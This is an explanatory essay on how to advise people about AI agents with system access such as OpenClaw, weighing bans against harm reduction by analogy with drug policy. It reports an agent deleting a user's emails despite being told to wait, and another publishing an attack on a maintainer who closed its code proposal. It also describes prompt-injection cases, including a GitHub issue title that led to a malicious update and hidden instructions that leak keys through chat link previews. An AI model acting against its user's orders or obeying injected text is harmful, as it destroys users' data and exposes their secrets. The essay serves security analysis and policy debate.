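# Prohibition or harm reduction: how to advise people about risky AI agents

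## What an AI agent with system access is and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending email, as well as answering questions. To do this, it needs system access, which is permission to read or change files, run programs, or act in a user's accounts. Large numbers of people began giving agents this access in early 2026, many through a free program called OpenClaw, and some lost data or left their passwords exposed to strangers.

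Security specialists, companies and governments disagree about what to tell the public about AI agents with system access. Some tell people not to give agents this access. Others expect many people to do so anyway and explain how to reduce the risk, an approach known in drug policy as harm reduction. A third group would rather change the products so that less depends on advice. Much of the disagreement stems from how agents work and how they fail.

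### How an agent works

A chatbot can help draft a reply to a colleague's email. An agent can in theory read the email, work out an answer and send it without anyone typing anything (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent wraps the model in an ordinary program that offers it tools, such as functions for opening a file, loading a web page or running a command. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program checks whether the permissions allow it, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model's next output may be another request. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* breaks this loop into five steps: load the context (the conversation so far, plus files from the agent's workspace), call the model, carry out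 the tool requests, save any updates, and respond.

Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize the latest sales report and email the summary to the team. The model's first output might be a request to search a folder. The program runs the search and returns some file names, and the next output might be a request to open one of them. The model then writes the summary and requests that the email tool send it. The user typed one sentence and the model picked the steps, which makes agents useful but also means nobody can list beforehand everything an agent will do.

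An agent's memory consists mostly of files. Using OpenClaw does not change the model; the program keeps continuity by writing notes to disk and loading them again later. Within a session, the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This "context window" has to hold the user's instructions along with every email, page and document that the agent has opened. When it fills up, the program condenses the older contents, a step called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which keeps the gist but loses some detail. The lost details can include the user's instructions.

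### Levels of access

How much damage a wrong step can do depends on what the tools can reach. From least to most, the usual levels run roughly like this:

1. Reading one folder. The agent can search and summarise the files in it but cannot alter them.
2. Reading and writing in one folder. It can now overwrite or delete, though only there.
3. Reading an account, such as a mailbox or a calendar.
4. Acting in an account: sending, deleting, booking, paying.
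5. Running commands inside a sealed-off environment that holds none of the owner's own files.
6. Running commands on the owner's everyday computer, where the agent can reach most of what the owner can.
7. Full control of that computer with the owner's logins, including a browser in which the owner has already signed in to everything. The developers of OpenClaw warn in their security guide that an agent attached to such a browser "can act as you" wherever those logins lead.

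The order is only rough, because read access is more dangerous than it looks. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an attacker can steal private data through an agent that has access to it, takes in content from strangers and can communicate with the outside. An agent that can read a mailbox and load web pages may already meet all three conditions, even without permission to change any files, because a request for a web address can itself carry information out.

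Two principles, least privilege and isolation, can help limit the damage. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Isolation means running it in a sandbox (a walled-off area of a computer), in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or on a separate device, so that it cannot reach the user's main files and passwords. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* treats the two as separate settings, one for where tools run and one for which tools the agent may use. One can also fail without the other. An agent on a spare laptop cannot reach the family photos on its owner's main computer, but if it is signed in to the owner's main email account, it can still reach the email.

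Another control is the approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, isolation (sandboxing) is off by default and commands run on the host computer without prompts, because OpenClaw assumes that the agent serves one trusted owner. Users who want more protection have to turn it on.

### OpenClaw and the agents that followed

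Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. He soon named it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's AI model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. He renamed it Moltbot in late January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. When he announced the OpenClaw name, he reported that the project had more than 100,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week.

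*Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within days and says Mac mini computers sold out because hobbyists wanted a separate machine for their agent. So a fair number of early users, though it is unclear how many, had isolation in mind before anyone advised them on it. But James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, thinks a lot of people simply run the program on their own laptop.

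OpenClaw's appeal is easy to see in an early story about a developer whose agent handled emails with car dealers for several days and got $4,200 off the price. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* credits this story with drawing attention to the program. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced that a foundation would look after the project. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026).

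By then the large AI companies were moving into the same market. *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK's October 2026 survey of personal agents, lists OpenClaw and Hermes alongside Google's Gemini Spark, OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot. Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Anthropic added Claude Duet in October, but only as a research preview with a waitlist for paying subscribers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

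Some newer agents run in the cloud instead of on the user's own computer. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can grant Muse read access without write access, or permission for a single task. Grok Bot also gives each agent its own computer in the cloud, according to *This Week in AI*, from the publisher O'Reilly. An error in such a product is less likely to affect files on the user's laptop, but it can still affect any account the user has connected.

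### Four ways harm arises

The best-known accident with OpenClaw was the agent's own mistake, and it happened to a specialist in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 Yue was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini, where it had handled a small test mailbox without trouble for weeks. Yue then pointed it at a real inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

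The agent started deleting emails. Yue, who was away from the machine, sent two differently worded orders to stop. Neither worked, so Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue's post about the incident drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

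Yue later attributed this to compaction. The real inbox was much bigger than the test one and filled the context window, and the shortened context no longer contained the order to wait. She was not certain of all of this, because she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one. On either account, the agent had been able to delete email all along, and only a written instruction restrained it. OpenClaw's developers describe such instructions as "soft guidance only" and leave hard enforcement to tool permissions, approval prompts and sandboxing. With read-only access, the agent could have made its suggestions but not deleted anything, whatever the compaction dropped.

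Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after those weeks without problems. That may be a little hard on her. If she was right about the technical cause, the fault depended on the size of the mailbox, and testing on a small one would not have revealed it. The agent later apologized and said it had saved the rule to its memory file. This was an improvement because compaction does not affect that file, but the rule was still only a written instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

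In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent reads and follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives the user's instructions and the material the agent is reading as one stream of text, with no reliable marker to separate them. Preventing strangers from messaging the agent does not solve the problem, because the hidden instructions can be in a document that the owner asked it to read. OpenClaw's developers tell users that the problem is "not solved", and Steinberger described it as unsolved across the industry.

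Krebs on Security describes an attack that began with one such instruction. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had set up an automated workflow in which a model read each new problem report on their GitHub page. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then used several further weaknesses to get the malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

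An insecure installation or add-on can also cause harm, even if nobody tricks the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester who later became OpenClaw's security adviser, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Anyone who came across a misconfigured one could read every password and key the agent used, and months of its owner's private messages. OpenClaw users also extend their agents with "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts written by other people. Infosecurity Magazine cites a count of more than 820 malicious skills among roughly 10,700 on the public marketplace, some of which installed software that records keystrokes.

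The program itself also had security flaws. SecurityWeek describes one that let an attacker run commands on a victim's machine after one click. The developers patched it on January 29, but researchers found the fix incomplete, and another release followed. Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has run a web server, as would the remedies, which are installing updates, using passwords and not exposing the control page.

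Other agents exceed their instructions by doing things nobody asked them to do. Willison (2026) describes a GitHub account, apparently an OpenClaw agent, that proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the proposal. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of such behaviour an owner asked for, so this classification is less certain than the one in Yue's case, where the instruction is on record. The agent also harmed someone who had not chosen to run it.

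### From bans to instructions

System access makes AI agents both useful and dangerous. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls this tension fundamental in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026). Advisers have responded with a range of messages.

The strictest approach is an enforced ban, a rule backed by an authority or employer that can punish or block the use. Chinese authorities placed such limits on OpenClaw in state offices in March 2026. The next strictest is a flat warning, which tells people not to do something and gives no instructions to those who do it anyway. Shea-Blymyer's advice was close to a flat warning, saying that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw for now.

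Security companies often prefer that people not run the program, but advise those who do on how to limit the risk. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* sets out the dangers, then offers tips to people who decide to run it at home anyway. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* recommends treating it as a research project and running it only in a disposable sandbox without access to sensitive data. The most permissive advice assumes people will use the program and explains how. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) reports an example from Singapore's government agencies. OpenClaw's own guide is another example, and advises users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later.

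Few advisers take a single position on whether to prohibit AI agents or reduce their harm. O'Reilly's advice, for example, depended on how much access the agent had. He told Infosecurity Magazine that "there is no risk-free way" to use OpenClaw and that he would not give it unrestricted access to his business, but that running it is completely fine on a separate machine with its own email account and credentials.

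## The case for telling people not to do it

Aikido's *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, by Dania Durnas, opens as a safety guide with only one step, "Don't use it". Aikido sells security software, so it has some interest in alarming readers, but Durnas's argument does not depend on trusting the company.

Agents are useful because they read emails, documents and web pages and act on them, which is also what prompt injection exploits. In Durnas's example, a user asks an agent to summarize some files, and one of them contains a notice asking for a new "webhook", an address to which a program automatically sends data. If the agent can change its own settings, it may add the attacker's address. Removing that ability prevents this attack, but the owner can then no longer ask the agent to set up a legitimate connection. Durnas doubts that filters can solve this, because nobody can write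 rules in advance for every way of phrasing an instruction.

If Durnas is right, anyone who writes a safety guide faces a dilemma. Durnas lists nine precautions, including read-only access, a separate machine, and switching off commands, browser control and web access. Someone who takes all nine ends up, in Durnas's view, with a version of ChatGPT that they have to host themselves, but anyone who takes fewer keeps a useful agent that an attacker can still hijack.

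The dilemma is weaker for some of the nine. Keeping logs and requiring a password for the control page don't limit what the agent can do. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can still sort and summarize it, which many people would find useful. But Durnas seems right on the central point, that an agent that reads text from strangers and can act on it remains open to attack, however carefully its owner sets it up.

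The attacks can also be hard to anticipate. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) summarizes an alert from CNCERT, China's computer emergency team, about an attack that works without the user clicking on anything. A hidden instruction leads the agent to write a web address that contains the user's keys or username. When the agent posts this address in a Telegram or Discord chat, the chat program fetches a preview of the page, which sends the data to the attacker. According to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs*, researchers at Zenity Labs showed that an injected instruction can also give an attacker lasting control of an OpenClaw agent through the program's own features.

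Trend Micro concluded that OpenClaw amplifies risks that all agents share and does not introduce new kinds. So a warning against OpenClaw alone would be too narrow, and a consistent opponent should object to giving any agent broad system access.

### What ordinary users can set up

Few people would think to turn off link previews to protect a password. Supporters of flat warnings doubt that ordinary users can carry out the precautions specialists recommend, even with instructions.

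Malwarebytes' *OpenClaw* repeats a list of precautions from Microsoft that starts with running the agent in a virtual machine or container with "default-deny egress", which means blocking every outgoing connection not on an approved list. Malwarebytes acknowledges that this may feel too technical, and says that using an agent with broad access safely is still an "experimental and technical" process. Durnas mentions a 28-page guide to securing OpenClaw.

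People who follow only part of such a guide may not notice what they have missed. The first precaution on Durnas's list is to make OpenClaw's control page reachable only from the computer it runs on. According to Conscia, this did not stop attacks through one flaw, CVE-2026-25253, because they worked through the victim's browser, which was already running on that computer. Anyone who had logged in to the control page and then opened a malicious link was at risk.

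Early users left many agents unprotected. According to Conscia, the internet-scanning company Censys found that publicly exposed OpenClaw installations grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 between January 25 and 31, 2026. The security researcher Maor Dayan counted 42,665 in a separate study. It is less clear that these users could not have secured their agents. According to Durnas, early versions accepted connections from any network by default, so anyone who installed the program on a cloud server without changing the settings exposed it to the whole internet.

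TechTarget argues from Summer Yue's lost emails that if an AI safety expert can lose control of an agent within minutes, less technical users should worry more. This is only partly convincing, because Yue presumably had the skill to prevent the deletions and blamed overconfidence. But beginners can be overconfident too, and they also lack her skill.

### Bans that an employer can enforce

A ban has a practical advantage over a guide even if users are competent, because it fits in one sentence and a security team can check compliance automatically. By mid-February 2026, most major security platforms for company computers could detect OpenClaw, according to Sentinel's *OpenClaw the AI agent that outran every security playbook* (2026). Adversa AI describes tools that also remove it with one click. Checking automatically whether an employee has set up an agent sensibly is much harder.

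Employers also have more reason to be strict, since an employee who connects an agent to the company's systems puts other people's data at risk. Sentinel cites measurements by the security company Bitdefender, which found employees linking corporate email, code and internal systems to their personal agents without oversight.

Several companies banned or restricted OpenClaw within weeks of its rise. Kakao, a South Korean internet company, told staff it was restricting the program on its internal network and work devices to protect company information. Financial News (2026) quotes Kakao's statement and reports similar restrictions at Naver and Danggeun, two other Korean technology companies. Meta banned it too, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), but that entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weaker evidence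 than a company statement.

Security Boulevard reports that Gartner, a research firm that advises corporate technology departments, called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". Gartner was particularly worried about employees running the program without their employer's permission or knowledge. An agent often stores the passwords and keys for many services in plain text, so an attacker who breaks into the computer can get into all those services. *Gartner Says Block OpenClaw. Here's What They Missed*, a blog post opposing the advice, quotes Gartner as telling companies to "block OpenClaw downloads and traffic immediately".

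In *Moltbook & OpenClaw*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons suggests that employers prohibit OpenClaw on work devices unless they have specifically approved and secured it. The firm also recommends monitoring for unauthorized use and training staff on the risks.

The Chinese restrictions of March 2026 varied in the same way. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some employees were not allowed to install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. Several organizations told staff who had already installed it to notify their superiors so that it could be checked for security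 and possibly removed. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the notices, and Reuters could not immediately verify the account (Parashuraman, 2026).

Chinese officials did not try to stop everyone from using OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that a national vulnerability database published security guidelines for the program in the same week. Cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to startups that built on it. A research center under Shenzhen's health commission had held a training session that drew thousands of people, according to Infosecurity Magazine. There is a reasonable case for restricting some users while encouraging others. A state bank that loses control of an agent endangers its customers' money, while a small startup has less to lose and may gain more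 from experimenting.

### Advice that nobody enforces

The arguments based on detection and control do not apply to someone using their own laptop at home. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports that OpenClaw claimed more than three million users by April 2026, and nobody inspects their computers. One of Bloomberg's sources said that a Chinese ban also covered the families of military personnel, but it is hard to see how an employer would check this.

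In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse". MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the authority urged both users and companies to keep such agents off sensitive systems. A company can make that advice a rule for its staff, but private users decide for themselves whether to follow it, and how many people obey such warnings is a separate question.

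Banks do not control their customers' computers, but they can refuse an agent at the login page. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents from its platforms, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks already require customers to log in themselves, so a customer who gives an agent a password is usually breaking the bank's rules. Enforcement is still patchy. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorized an agent or it had gained access some other way.

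Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, tells customers not to share their usernames and passwords with anyone. This rule is probably the best example of what a flat warning can do well. People can follow it without knowing what a sandbox is, and they cannot easily persuade themselves that they have half complied. It also does not rule out read-only access, which most banks have authorized or are moving towards.

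### When a guide sounds like approval

Official advice on agents often combines prohibitions with instructions. On May 1, 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance for organizations, which NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) introduces. In the full text, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organizations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what people do with OpenClaw, since most mailboxes contain something sensitive.

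One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they are so strict about broad access. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and, to save time, gives it access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action, so the company takes longer to notice.

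The same document contains more than a hundred recommended practices for people who build and run agents. The agencies recommend expanding an agent's access in stages and requiring human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The guidance is therefore a mixed case, since it prohibits some uses and gives detailed instructions for making the rest safer.

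Critics of safer-use advice can object that people will read it as approval, because a public authority that explains how to do something appears to accept that people will do it. Readers may forget the conditions attached to the advice. They may also complete only a few of the steps and trust the agent more than they should.

There is little direct evidence of this for agents, but the publicity for the joint guidance shows how conditions can get lost. The announcement from CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, summarizes the recommendations in four points, keeping the warning against broad access but omitting the limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Someone who read only the announcement would learn that AI agents need monitoring and layered defenses, but not that the agencies want to keep AI agents away from sensitive work altogether.

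Partial safeguards can mislead people in a similar way. OpenClaw arranged for the scanning service VirusTotal to check the skills on its marketplace for malware. According to it-daily's *A free AI agent with no guardrails*, OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can misdirect an agent in ordinary language that contains no recognizable virus. A user who sees that a skill has passed a scan may not know this. A flat warning avoids the problem because it offers no reassurance. Other fields have better evidence on whether guides make people use risky things more, or more carelessly.

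### Waiting, and the habits people form meanwhile

Many people who advise against agents only want others to wait. In December 2025, before OpenClaw became popular, Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, about web browsers with a built-in agent. Gartner recommended that companies block these browsers until they could manage the risks adequately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. One risk was that employees would have the browser complete their security training.

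Waiting does little harm if the task is small. Durnas suggests that anyone who values their data should organize their inbox by hand for now. The six agencies similarly recommend that organizations put reversibility and containing risk ahead of "efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. They also point out that a company may be able to simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

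Events in 2026 partly support this advice. By the autumn, people who had avoided OpenClaw in February could choose from better-isolated products such as Muse. Gartner had also broadened its own advice by then. *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), a Chinese-language Gartner webinar recorded in May, lists how to use OpenClaw safely among its topics and mentions growing demand from employees.

It is less clear when people should stop waiting. Prompt injection remained unsolved, and Gartner had already warned that companies with little tolerance for risk might need to block AI browsers for longer, since agents would go on making mistakes. People also give up more by waiting as agents improve. A programmer who goes without a capable coding agent loses far more than someone who sorts their own email.

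Another argument for caution applies even if today's agents are fairly safe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an option called "dangerously skip permissions" that lets it act without asking for approval. Someone may use this option for months without an accident and reasonably conclude that it is fine. But if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, there is never an obvious moment to reconsider, and the user may end up giving a much more powerful agent the same freedom out of habit.

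Weighing an agent's risks and benefits case by case does not help much, because users see the benefits every day but don't see the risks until something goes wrong. It is better to decide in advance how much damage would be acceptable, such as losing every file on a spare machine, and to set hard limits that keep the agent from doing more. The user can then let it work freely within those limits. This is an argument against careless use, but it does not require a ban.

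## The case for harm reduction

Harm reduction policies aim to lower the damage a risky activity does, whether or not the activity declines. Flat warnings and bans are forms of use reduction, which aims to have fewer people do the activity, or do it less often. The difference became urgent in the 1980s, when people who injected drugs were catching HIV from shared needles and health services had to decide whether to give them clean ones.

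### Clean needles

Drug users themselves started one of the first harm reduction programs. In 1981 the Junkiebond, a union of heroin users in Rotterdam, began handing out sterile syringes, according to Collins, Clifasefi and colleagues (2012), in *Current Status, Historical Highlights, and Basic Principles of Harm Reduction*. Three years later Amsterdam's health service agreed to supply syringes in bulk, and the union's members distributed them and collected the used ones. The city wanted to control an outbreak of hepatitis B, as *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* explains, but preventing HIV soon became a much larger purpose. The program exchanged 100,000 needles and syringes in 1985 and 720,000 in 1988, according to the psychologist Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction*.

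In Liverpool, health officials took the initiative. Cheap heroin had reached the city, and local treatment services, which mostly aimed at abstinence, could not cope with the number of people injecting it. In 1985 the regional health authority opened a drop-in center that offered clean needles and advice on safer drug use. Doctors could also prescribe methadone or, in difficult cases, heroin. The staff wanted to reach people who avoided clinics, keep in touch with them and help them change their habits.

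The British government was more cautious. In March 1988 its drug advisers recommended making sterile needles widely available. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the minister Tony Newton accepted that services should help people inject more safely, but only as "an intermediate goal in getting them to stop drug misuse altogether". He thought the evidence from 15 pilot exchanges was too thin to recommend more of them, but he promised guidance on running exchanges responsibly to local agencies that had already set up their own.

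Amsterdam residents who used both syringe exchange and drug substitution treatment had a much lower risk of HIV, although *Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs* attributes part of the city's fall in infections to other changes, such as shifts in the drug market.

### The principles

*What is Harm Reduction?* (2021), a statement from the advocacy group Harm Reduction International, describes harm reduction as being for people "unable or unwilling to stop". Almost all owners of AI agents are unwilling rather than unable, since they can uninstall the program at any time. In one respect, this makes the case for harm reduction weaker for agents than for heroin, because it depends more on whether warnings can change people's minds.

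Practitioners accept that some people will continue, so they rank the possible outcomes by how much damage they do and try to prevent the worst first. For *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* (2017), Hawk, Coulter and colleagues interviewed 23 patients and 17 staff at an American HIV clinic. One staff member described a patient who injected drugs every day. A colleague had told the patient that if she could inject every day, she could also take her HIV medicine every day, before injecting. The colleague reasoned that untreated HIV would kill her before the drugs did. The medicine brought the virus down to undetectable levels. This is one anecdote from a clinic that believes in the approach, so it is weak evidence of how often such advice works, but the reasoning applies to other risks. Someone with an AI agent, for example, might protect the passwords to their bank and main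 email account before worrying about whether the agent misfiles documents.

Practitioners also treat any step toward less risk as worthwhile. Marlatt compares risk to temperature, which one can turn down gradually. A smoker who cannot quit can switch to nicotine patches or gum. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) gives the example of pub glasses that break into fine particles instead of sharp pieces, which makes fights less dangerous even if nobody drinks less. Similarly, an owner who insists on connecting an agent to their email might agree to read-only access.

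This principle fits some agent risks better than others. Backups reduce the damage from accidental deletion even if the owner takes no other precaution. But half the precautions may give much less than half the protection against an attacker, who needs only one way in. For example, owners who limited access to OpenClaw's control page to their own computer were still exposed to the flaw that worked through their browser.

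Finally, practitioners try not to shame people, both out of respect for their dignity and because people who expect condemnation stay away from help. Marlatt complains that most American treatment programs of the 1990s refused to admit anyone still using drugs, so people had to abstain to get treatment meant to help them abstain. Employers can make a similar mistake with agents. Chinese organizations told staff who had already installed OpenClaw to report it, and an employee who expects to be punished has a reason to keep quiet.

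Shame is probably less of a problem for people who use agents at home than for heroin users, who face prosecution and widespread contempt. Other enthusiasts often admire people who run agents with few restrictions.

### The abstinence violation effect

Supporters of harm reduction also worry that someone who breaks a rule of total avoidance once may then give up all restraint. Psychologists call this the "abstinence violation effect". *Relapse Prevention* (Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt, 1999) explains how it works in people trying to stop drinking.

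Suppose someone who has resolved never to drink again has a drink at a party. They might decide they were unprepared for the party and plan better for the next one. Or they might conclude that they have no willpower and will never be able to stop. They are then likely to feel guilty, may drink more to escape the guilt, and may see no point in trying to stop. Larimer and colleagues stress that a lapse does not inevitably become a relapse, and that much depends on how the person explains the lapse.

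Some evidence suggests that dieters have the same feelings. *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment studies of appetite and affect* covers two studies in which dieters reported more guilt and a stronger sense of failure during lapses than at randomly chosen moments. These results support the emotional part of the theory but do not show that guilt made anyone eat more afterwards.

It is unclear whether the effect applies to AI agents. An employee might connect an agent to a work account against the rules, decide that the rule is now broken anyway, and give the agent access to everything else. But the theory concerns people who have committed to abstaining, and most people who install an agent have not. People can also become careless without guilt, as Summer Yue did, because nothing has gone wrong so far.

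A simpler argument, independent of this psychology, is that people who ignore a flat warning still need to know which accounts to disconnect and which settings to change, and the warning does not include that information.

### "Try not to, but if you do"

Kyle Tobener, then head of security at the software company Copado, made this argument about computer security in general at Black Hat, a large security conference, in August 2022. He had learned about harm reduction through a relative's addiction. The slides for the talk, Tobener (2022), in *Harm Reduction*, set out a framework with three parts:

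1. Accept that risk-taking behaviors are here to stay.
2. Prioritize reducing their negative consequences.
3. Be compassionate when giving guidance.

Tobener wants security staff to replace "don't do that" with "try not to do that, but if you do", followed by ways to do it more safely.

One of Tobener's examples came from that year's Super Bowl, when the cryptocurrency company Coinbase ran an advertisement showing little but a QR code bouncing around the screen. Security experts on Twitter told people never to scan a code from an unknown source. In Dark Reading's *How IT Teams Can Use 'Harm Reduction' for Better Cybersecurity Outcomes*, Tobener objects that people were going to scan it anyway. The experts could have explained how to recognize a fake website, but people who were only told "never" and scanned the code anyway learned nothing about what to look for.

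Tobener also ranks imperfect options. An employee who uses their own password manager instead of the company's is breaking a rule, but is safer than one who uses none. For logging in, a code from an authenticator app is better than one sent by text message, which is better than no second code.

Most of Tobener's evidence comes from medicine, drug policy and sex education. The security research he cites found that training does not stop people from falling for phishing and that people reuse passwords. This supports his claim that risky behavior will continue, but it does not show that safer-use advice would work better than a warning.

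A few months before Tobener's talk, Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published safer-use advice under the same name. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and people in both countries relied on the messaging app Telegram for news and for contact with their families. *Telegram Harm Reduction for Users in Russia and Ukraine* (EFF, 2022) called Telegram "certainly not the most secure messaging app". Its group chats had no end-to-end encryption, so the company could see their contents, and private chats had it only if the user turned on a "secret chat" setting.

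Galperin told Michigan Public (2022) that there was a significant risk of an insider or hacker exposing chats to the Russian government. The guide still explains how to use Telegram more safely, rather than telling everyone to leave it. It covers how to turn on secret chats, protect an account with a second login step, and make messages delete themselves in case soldiers or police seize the phone.

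The advice also depends on the reader. Many Ukrainians in a war zone needed news more than perfect encryption, so the guide accepts that they may reasonably stay on Telegram for most purposes. Russians organizing protests faced arrest if the authorities read their messages, so EFF told them to move sensitive group chats to another app, such as Signal. Some readers could not switch because sanctions and censorship could block their access to app stores, so the safer settings mattered most for them.

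The case for a guide to Telegram was unusually strong because giving up the app could cut people off from their families in a war. Few people would lose anything comparable by giving up an AI agent. The practice of giving different advice to people with different risks applies more easily to agents. For example, a hobbyist with a spare laptop should not get the same instructions as an accountant whose laptop holds clients' tax records.

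### Letting an agent loose in a sandbox

Some programmers already follow a version of this approach with coding agents. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) describes a talk he gave to a group of Claude Code users. They cheered when he told them always to use the option that skips approval prompts, but nobody cheered when he then told them never to use it.

Willison meant both. With approvals on, he had to watch the agent and approve its actions every few steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, also describes frequent approval requests as a burden on users. With approvals off, Willison could give the agent a problem and do something else. He once asked it to get a text-recognition model running on hardware that was difficult to set up. The agent took 40 minutes and needed three more prompts from him, and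 he had breakfast while it worked.

Willison's reason for "never" is prompt injection, a term he coined. He thinks users should assume that anyone who can get text into the model controls what the agent does next. Durnas starts from much the same premise and concludes that people should not use OpenClaw, whereas Willison concludes that they should run agents where an attacker who takes control gains little. He did the text-recognition job inside a container, a type of sandbox, though he prefers sandboxes on someone else's computer. He also recommends limiting which websites the agent can reach, so that a hijacked agent cannot send private data to an attacker, but he finds this much harder than limiting its access to files. In November 2026 he was still testing sandboxes, including one that lets an agent use an online service without seeing the password or key for it.

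Willison replaces approval prompts, which need constant attention, with isolation, which he can set up once. This suits his work because most of his code is public, so a leak would do him little harm. Someone who wants an agent to answer their email cannot isolate it from private data, because the agent has to work with that data.

*So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, deals with this harder case. Jim Gumbley, the firm's information security officer, wrote in February 2026 that it had restricted OpenClaw on its own systems, but he doubted that the restriction could last indefinitely if such agents were as productive as their supporters claimed. He therefore advised people who wanted to experiment to take precautions such as using a separate machine, assuming that an attacker will eventually compromise it, and giving the agent only keys that expire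 quickly. He also warned that no sandbox removes the trade-off between usefulness and risk, and advised readers to keep agents away from sensitive data for now.

### The claim that refusal drives use out of sight

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives employers a further reason to consider harm reduction. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), he argues that when a security team says no to agents, employees adopt them anyway, with "zero telemetry and generally no off switch". Telemetry here means the records that let a company see what an agent is doing.

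Suppose an employee asks to use an agent to summarize customer complaints, and the security team refuses. If the employee then connects a personal agent to their work email, the company does not know which messages it reads or where it sends them. If something goes wrong, the company may not find out, and it cannot shut the agent off. If the company had approved an agent it chose itself, it could have limited the agent's access, kept records and disconnected it in an emergency. Clinton also warns that approving agents without controls leads to incidents. He proposes a four-question risk check to find the conditions under which a company could approve a particular use.

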